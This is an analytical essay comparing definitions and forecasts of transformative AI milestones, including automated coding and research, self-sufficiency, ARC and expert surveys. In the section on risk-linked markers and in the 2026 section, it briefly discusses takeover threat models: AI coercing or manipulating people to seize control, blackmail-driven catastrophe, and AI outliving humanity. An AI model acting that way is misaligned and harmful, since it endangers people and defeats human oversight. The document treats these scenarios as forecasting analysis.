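Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved towards research. He now publishes them with the AI Futures Project, which uses a series of capability milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, April 2026) defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) kept essentially the same test. A later milestone is AI at least as good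 as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

They prefer to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. In August Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He estimated that the gain doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times, a gain of 19. Reaching it would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to around May 2028. They also extrapolate the revenue of the leading AI company and the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen their estimates to fit what they already believed. Revenue is an economic measure, but it covers only one company, much like the market values that Kokotajlo had accepted as a better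 guide in 2020.

By November the forecasts had moved earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

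Like Cotra's definition, the forecasts are conditional. They apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The results of the tests are also hard to observe. No company will ever have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders have to infer which it would choose.

Capability measures can mislead as well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasts based on them rely too much on tidy test problems that a computer can mark. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than in those tests. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. If he is right, automated research is further away than Kokotajlo thinks, but a later date is no reason to go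 back to using growth as the marker.

### Markers tied more closely to risk

Cotra has since proposed a milestone more directly connected to takeover. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes a self-sufficient AI population, which is a set of AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and repair the robots that do all this. At the start of 2026, she thought this might happen within five years and more likely than not would happen within ten.

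The reasoning behind the self-sufficiency milestone is that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, because otherwise they would shut down soon afterwards. Unlike automated innovation, this milestone depends on deployment. An AI that *could* run a power station doesn't count while people still run every power station. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to.

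Self-sufficiency may come too late to serve as a deadline, though. Cotra accepts that AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, perhaps by manipulating or coercing them, and she says nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before adopting safety measures. Kokotajlo's scenarios also include AI systems causing a catastrophe as part of a blackmail attempt and people causing one by accident, neither of which would require power stations that run without humans.

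Each of these proposals relies on a single event as the marker. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) instead asks which large effect of AI will come first. The candidates include faster growth, faster research, changes in how people form beliefs and make decisions, and shifts of power between states or companies. The order matters because each change affects who holds power and what tools people have when the next one arrives. Forethought sketches three possible paths but doesn't use them to compare markers of risk. The paths still have fairly clear implications for growth and research, which the last two columns of the table list.

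| Path | What happens first | Would growth give a warning? | Would automated research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence | No | Yes, if outsiders can see what is happening inside AI companies |
| Turbocharged economy | AI agents raise output in many industries, while research speeds up but still needs people | Yes | Partial automation would, but full automation comes later |
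| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Probably not | No |

Faster growth is a good marker of existential risk only if the economy changes first. In that case, a funder would need the marker least, because mass redundancies and new billionaires would already have made AI a major political issue.

Forethought thinks many people plan only for the silent path, perhaps because it's easier to picture. It doubts that AI will have so little effect beforehand, since today's systems already seem close to powering important changes and technology rarely advances in large jumps. It also thinks people can influence the order. If better forecasting and coordination tools came first, for instance, they might help societies handle more dangerous AI. The same tools could also mislead people on a large scale, which is Kokotajlo's worry about public reasoning.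 A funder who watched only growth or research might miss the chance to influence whether the tools helped people or misled them.

### Danger and growth in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. American output per hour rose by only 2.1% over the year. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that dangerous capabilities can arrive before faster growth. The support is limited, because OpenAI assigned the rating itself and a dangerous capability is not a point of no return. OpenAI was still able to restrict the model, and did so. Ordinary growth in 2026 is also consistent with growth taking off in 2029 while people are still in control.

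However, some forecasters have already gone wrong by relying on growth. Around 2020, people told Kokotajlo that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 must also see close to a 50% chance of world growth reaching 8% a year by 2025. Growth did not approach 8%, which by their reasoning should have made transformative AI by 2032 look much less likely. Meanwhile, AI became far more capable, and according to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Measures of AI research also reflected this change, but world economic growth barely did.

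Christiano now thinks an AI takeover could come well before his growth test, which Kokotajlo criticised, could give a result. The test requires four years of growth at about 19%, and those years have not begun. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano expects very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Zvi considers it an unlikely but realistic possibility that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

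## How the milestone differs from what AI researchers aim at

Defining advanced AI by research instead of economic growth brings funders closer to what AI researchers study. The two groups still want different things from a definition, and this suggests a third objection to the milestone. Nobody seems to have made it in full, because critics have mostly attacked economic definitions of AGI rather than automated innovation, but several sources supply parts of it:

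- AI researchers study what systems can do and how they work.
- Whether AI transforms the world also depends on prices, laws and how widely people adopt it.
- Researchers' benchmarks, expertise and forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence about the milestone.
- Funders and researchers may use the same words for different things and misunderstand each other.

The clearest written version of this objection is in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which discusses definitions of AGI based on replacing workers. The paper objects that economic value "is not a cognitive property", so such a definition combines a claim about what a system can do with the economics of using it. It accepts that this may suit a forecast about jobs, and that AI matters to society largely because of its effect on work. It criticizes people who present the result as a measurement of intelligence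 without arguing that it is one.

Definitions of transformative AI based on growth depend much more on prices, laws and adoption than the automated innovation milestone does, since that milestone concerns only what AI systems could do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also lists the automation of research separately from transformative AI, which it describes in terms of large-scale impact rather than capability.

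The objection is therefore weaker against automated innovation than against the growth definitions. But Karnofsky's milestone is still about getting a particular kind of work done, while many researchers want to measure the abilities behind the work.

### Learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but the first learned from a hundred games and the second from a hundred million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Someone who just wanted a chess opponent would have no reason to prefer it unless it was cheaper.

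ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* quotes Chollet's formal definition of intelligence from 2019. He defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. ARC Prize, which runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, warns that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited training data. Its puzzles therefore avoid language and specialist knowledge, and require only basic concepts that people are born with or learn very early.

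In 2024 ARC Prize described the view that AGI means automating most economically valuable work as "consensus but wrong". It now calls this "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". The newer wording is compatible with using automation as a milestone, because a funder planning for AI's effects doesn't need a measure of intelligence.

The two targets may also be connected. ARC Prize says that AI must be able to learn skills, form abstractions and reason generally before it can accelerate innovation. In *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, tobycrisford (2024) quotes Chollet's view that general intelligence is for dealing with novelty and uncertainty. Research involves a lot of both, and no model can train on discoveries nobody has made. If Chollet is right, his tests are fairly direct evidence about Karnofsky's milestone.

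But Karnofsky allowed for a collection of specialised systems. Suppose such a collection could turn new ideas into resources, resources into more AI, and more AI into further ideas. It would be just as dangerous even if no system in it learned as efficiently as a child. Whether a collection could do this without Chollet's kind of intelligence is an empirical question, and more useful to debate than whose definition is correct.

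AI can apparently do very well in unfamiliar test environments before it can take over research, even in AI research, where automation has gone furthest. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), four leading AI companies reported ARC scores for their models in 2025, but the models' reasoning was still limited to areas their knowledge covered. In the newest test, ARC-AGI-3, a system must explore unfamiliar environments, work out what the goal is, plan and remember. In September 2026 ARC Prize gave OpenAI's Astra model 62.7% on its standard set-up, and 99.9% on one with features OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model keeps in view. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is still March 2028.

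Researchers and funders might reasonably prefer different scores. A researcher measuring how well the model itself learns would exclude as much outside help as possible. A funder should count any software that helps, since an AI company would use such software for research too.

A benchmark score also doesn't show how much the system costs to run. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI's older o3 model cost about $30 for each ARC task in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original ARC test for 52 cents a task. If the cost of research work fell similarly, a company that could afford only one AI researcher might be able to afford fifty.

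### Comparing AI with people

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains that the scale also separates narrow systems from general ones, and that it rates what a system can do rather than how it does it. A Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an Expert system at least as well as the top tenth. A system doesn't have to be deployed to be rated, so legal and social barriers to deployment don't affect its level.

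Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* suggests that reaching Competent AGI on this scale would probably be enough to bring about the transformative AI that concerns funders. That is plausible for ordinary work, since employers still pay the half of skilled workers in any job who are no better than the median. It is less plausible for research. A few exceptional people may make many of the important discoveries, so a system could be Competent at most tasks and still add little to physics.

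Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities. They take the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test results, and give each one a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and nothing for storing long-term memories. (Several generations of models have come out since.)

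Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation or how AI will spread through the economy. It doesn't directly predict automated innovation either. Hearing counts for as much as mathematics in the score, so a completely deaf AI could score at most 90%, even if it had solved every open problem in chemistry. An AI could also score 100% without being able to do research, because 100% means matching a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults can't design a vaccine. Such an AI could learn, though, so a company could presumably train many copies of it as scientists.

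The test also penalises workarounds that a funder might not mind. Current models make up for poor long-term memory by keeping huge amounts of text in view, and for unreliable recall by searching for facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of general ability. They expect the memory workaround to fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of context. Many research projects take years, so this weakness would hold back automated innovation too. Relying on search should matter less, since scientists look things up all the time without doing worse science.

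Their paper also describes other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One is Recursive AI, which could do all AI research and development without people. Another is Replacement AI, which could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Automated innovation falls between the two, since it covers far more than AI research but not the ordinary jobs outside research. Nothing on their list matches automated innovation, although they include AI that could engineer a pandemic or run cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems.

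These researchers also care about science. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another framework based on human cognition, opens with AGI's potential to accelerate scientific discovery. But it treats this as a possible benefit of AGI, whereas Karnofsky made it the test for transformative AI.

### Researchers who prefer economic tests

Some people in AI have always thought in economic terms. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 about machines that could take over any human function in an organisation, and discussed their abilities and impact in purely economic terms.

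OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The company also reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars in value without being generally intelligent. METR groups the profit test with other definitions based on economic effects, including one that requires world output to grow by 10% a year.

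Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he would identify it with an "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes if it does a job without revealing that it's an AI and the employer then hires it. By his criterion, AI becomes transformative once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This is very close to the jobs clause in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, which set a threshold of more than half of all wages.

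Togelius (2025), an AI researcher, sees a problem with tests of this kind because the work people do for money keeps changing. Even jobs that have kept the same titles since he was born 45 years ago now involve quite different tasks. Someone could define AGI by the tasks that were valuable in January 2025, but a list made a year later would give the term a different meaning.

As a milestone, automated innovation handles change better than a list of jobs does, because if people take up new kinds of research work, AI systems have to be able to do that work too before they meet it. But nobody can write a fixed test for this milestone, so it will never be as convenient for researchers as a benchmark.

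The table compares four of these targets with automated innovation.

| Target | Could AI reach it without automating all research? | Could AI automate all research without reaching it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning as efficiently as people do | Yes, if research also needs abilities or resources it lacks | Possibly, if many specialised systems work together |
| The Competent level for general systems | Yes, if research depends on exceptional ability | Possibly, if it is poor at most other tasks |
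| Full marks on all ten mental abilities | Yes, at least until it has trained as a scientist | Yes, for example if it can't hear |
| Passing as a worker in half of all jobs, weighted by money | Yes, since the jobs need not include research | Possibly, if its skills don't carry over to other jobs |

None of the four guarantees automated innovation, but progress towards any of them would make it more likely. An AI that learned well, matched skilled adults at most tasks or could do most jobs would have many of the abilities that research requires.

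### Whether AI research needs a single goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) want the field to stop organising itself around AGI, rather than define it better. Widespread use of the term suggests that researchers agree on a goal when they don't, and its vagueness makes it hard to say what result would count against a claim. It also lets people present political and ethical choices as technical ones.

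One of their complaints is "generality debt", meaning that researchers who say a system will be able to do anything can put off deciding what it should do, who will use it and how to test it. Another is that money and luck often determine which goals the field adopts. OpenAI's economic definition is one of their examples, and they doubt that an emphasis on profit will lead to the most useful products. They are also sceptical of ARC because they think it encourages researchers to chase high scores that attract publicity.

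They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. They accept that a better account of AGI might avoid some of the problems, but they think the term has so many utopian and dystopian associations that a careful definition wouldn't remove the hype.

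Some of these criticisms apply to automated innovation too. People already use "automated research" to mean both AI research alone and science as a whole, which creates the false impression of agreement that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe. The milestone also doesn't specify which research matters most. A funder would care a great deal whether AI had first learned to design vaccines or pathogens, but neither ability counts toward a target that requires AI to do everything.

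The natural reply is that a funder is choosing a milestone to forecast, and can forecast it without wanting scientists to pursue it. Convergence Analysis similarly adopts transformative AI as a milestone because it focuses attention on AI's social and technical impact.

This answers most of the argument, since Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are addressing researchers. But an event that some people forecast can become a goal for others. OpenAI has now made automated AI research an official target and set a date for it. Karnofsky may have had nothing to do with that, but a funder who constantly talks about a milestone could make it seem worth pursuing.

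A funder could also follow their advice and use several specific markers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on whether AI can carry out highly sophisticated cyberattacks, do expert-level virology and conduct AI research and development fully autonomously. It argues that AI will gain these capabilities at different times, and that an AI that doesn't count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car could still threaten national security. Researchers can test for each capability separately, so this approach fits their work more easily than a single milestone covering all of science.

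### What researchers want and what they expect

In 2025 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. This suggests that AGI isn't the main goal for most of the field. It doesn't show that three quarters of respondents oppose AGI, because they had to choose between aims that many might share. About 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though some may have changed their minds since.

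The dates researchers give depend heavily on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts asked some of them about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2047. The survey asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2116.

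Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Perhaps people think of writing code or translating a letter when they read "task", and of nurses and judges when they read "occupation". The gap means a funder could use the same survey to argue for preparing within 20 years or for leaving the problem to the next century.

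In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts for a different target, AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

These dates are close to the 2047 from the AI Impacts survey, but the questions were quite different. The 2026 definition excludes occupations that are mainly physical, which should make it easier to meet. These dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century. They would be later without that condition, because the median expert gave a 20% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100.

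The same term can mean different things in different surveys. In Müller and Bostrom's 2014 survey, high-level machine intelligence only had to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. None of these surveys' headline dates is for automated innovation, so anyone who uses them has to add an argument about how the surveyed milestone relates to it. Karnofsky made such an argument explicitly, reasoning that machines able to do every task could also do research.

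Karnofsky suspected that surveys could be wrong in either direction. People who agree to answer may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and they may underestimate problems outside their own specialities. But they may also extrapolate from past progress without allowing for the money and new researchers entering the field. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, add that only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the survey's creators had run.

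### What AI expertise can settle

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that better surveys of AI researchers still wouldn't settle whether AI will transform society. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect it to, and "skeptics", who don't. In their view, the two sides disagree mainly about three questions that knowing how a language model works doesn't answer: whether a machine can be intelligent and how we would know, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast technology, and whether innovation will keep overcoming obstacles.

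They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who says that optimists and pessimists differ because of mood rather than technical disagreement, and attributes his own fears to being "mildly depressed". They want far more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology in the debate.

If they are right, it matters less that the milestone isn't what AI researchers study, because researchers have no special authority over AI's social effects. But this should give funders little reassurance, because Karnofsky's original 10% estimate came largely from conversations with AI researchers, and his comparison with the industrial revolution depends on a view of history that is also open to dispute.

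Sceptics make the same kinds of assumption. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, who disputes that technology will keep accelerating, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in the early 2000s and predicted that it would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising.

Their criticism works better against Ray Kurzweil, who treats accelerating progress almost as a law of the universe, than against the case for automated innovation. They say anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to argue that technology will continue to progress exponentially, but Karnofsky doesn't have to assume this. He argues that progress would speed up because AI would end the shortage of researchers, and economists can partly check that argument by estimating the returns to research and how easily machines replace people. He can also leave open whether machines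 are truly intelligent, since people can test whether a drug designed by AI works without settling that question.

But economists don't agree with each other any more than AI researchers do. Their forecasts for growth under AI depend on what they assume about bottlenecks, so a funder who relied on them instead still wouldn't get a reliable date.

Judging the milestone also requires expertise that neither group has. Chemists, for example, are the people to ask whether AI can do all the work of a chemistry laboratory. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat claims about AI replacing experts without asking those experts. People could easily make the same mistake with automated innovation, because most of those who discuss it work on AI or economics.

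Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in the coming transformation can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. A funder who publishes an early date for automated innovation could add to that pressure, even while trying to prepare people for the danger.

### What the laboratories aim at

The gap between funders and researchers has narrowed, because researchers at some AI companies now study part of what funders want to forecast. OpenAI openly aims to automate AI research, and Anthropic publishes a measure of how much of its research its models lead. AI companies' definitions of AGI still vary, however. Google, for example, defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, without mentioning research.

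The AAAI survey suggests that most researchers have different priorities from the companies. But a forecast shouldn't weight all researchers equally. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies, and that this gives industry researchers an advantage in setting the field's goals. They mean this as a criticism, but it's also a reason for a funder to pay more attention to what a few companies are trying to build than to what most researchers would like.

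More importantly, the companies' goal is narrower than Karnofsky's and closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call Recursive AI. The researchers who could say how close AI is to automating medicine or materials science mostly don't work at AI companies, and many of them probably don't see their work as related to the milestone.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the term "AGI" has become unhelpful because today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. The term "automated research" could become unhelpful for the same reason. If OpenAI announces an automated AI researcher in 2028, many people will take it to mean that machines can now do science, and funders will have to explain that most of science still depends on people.
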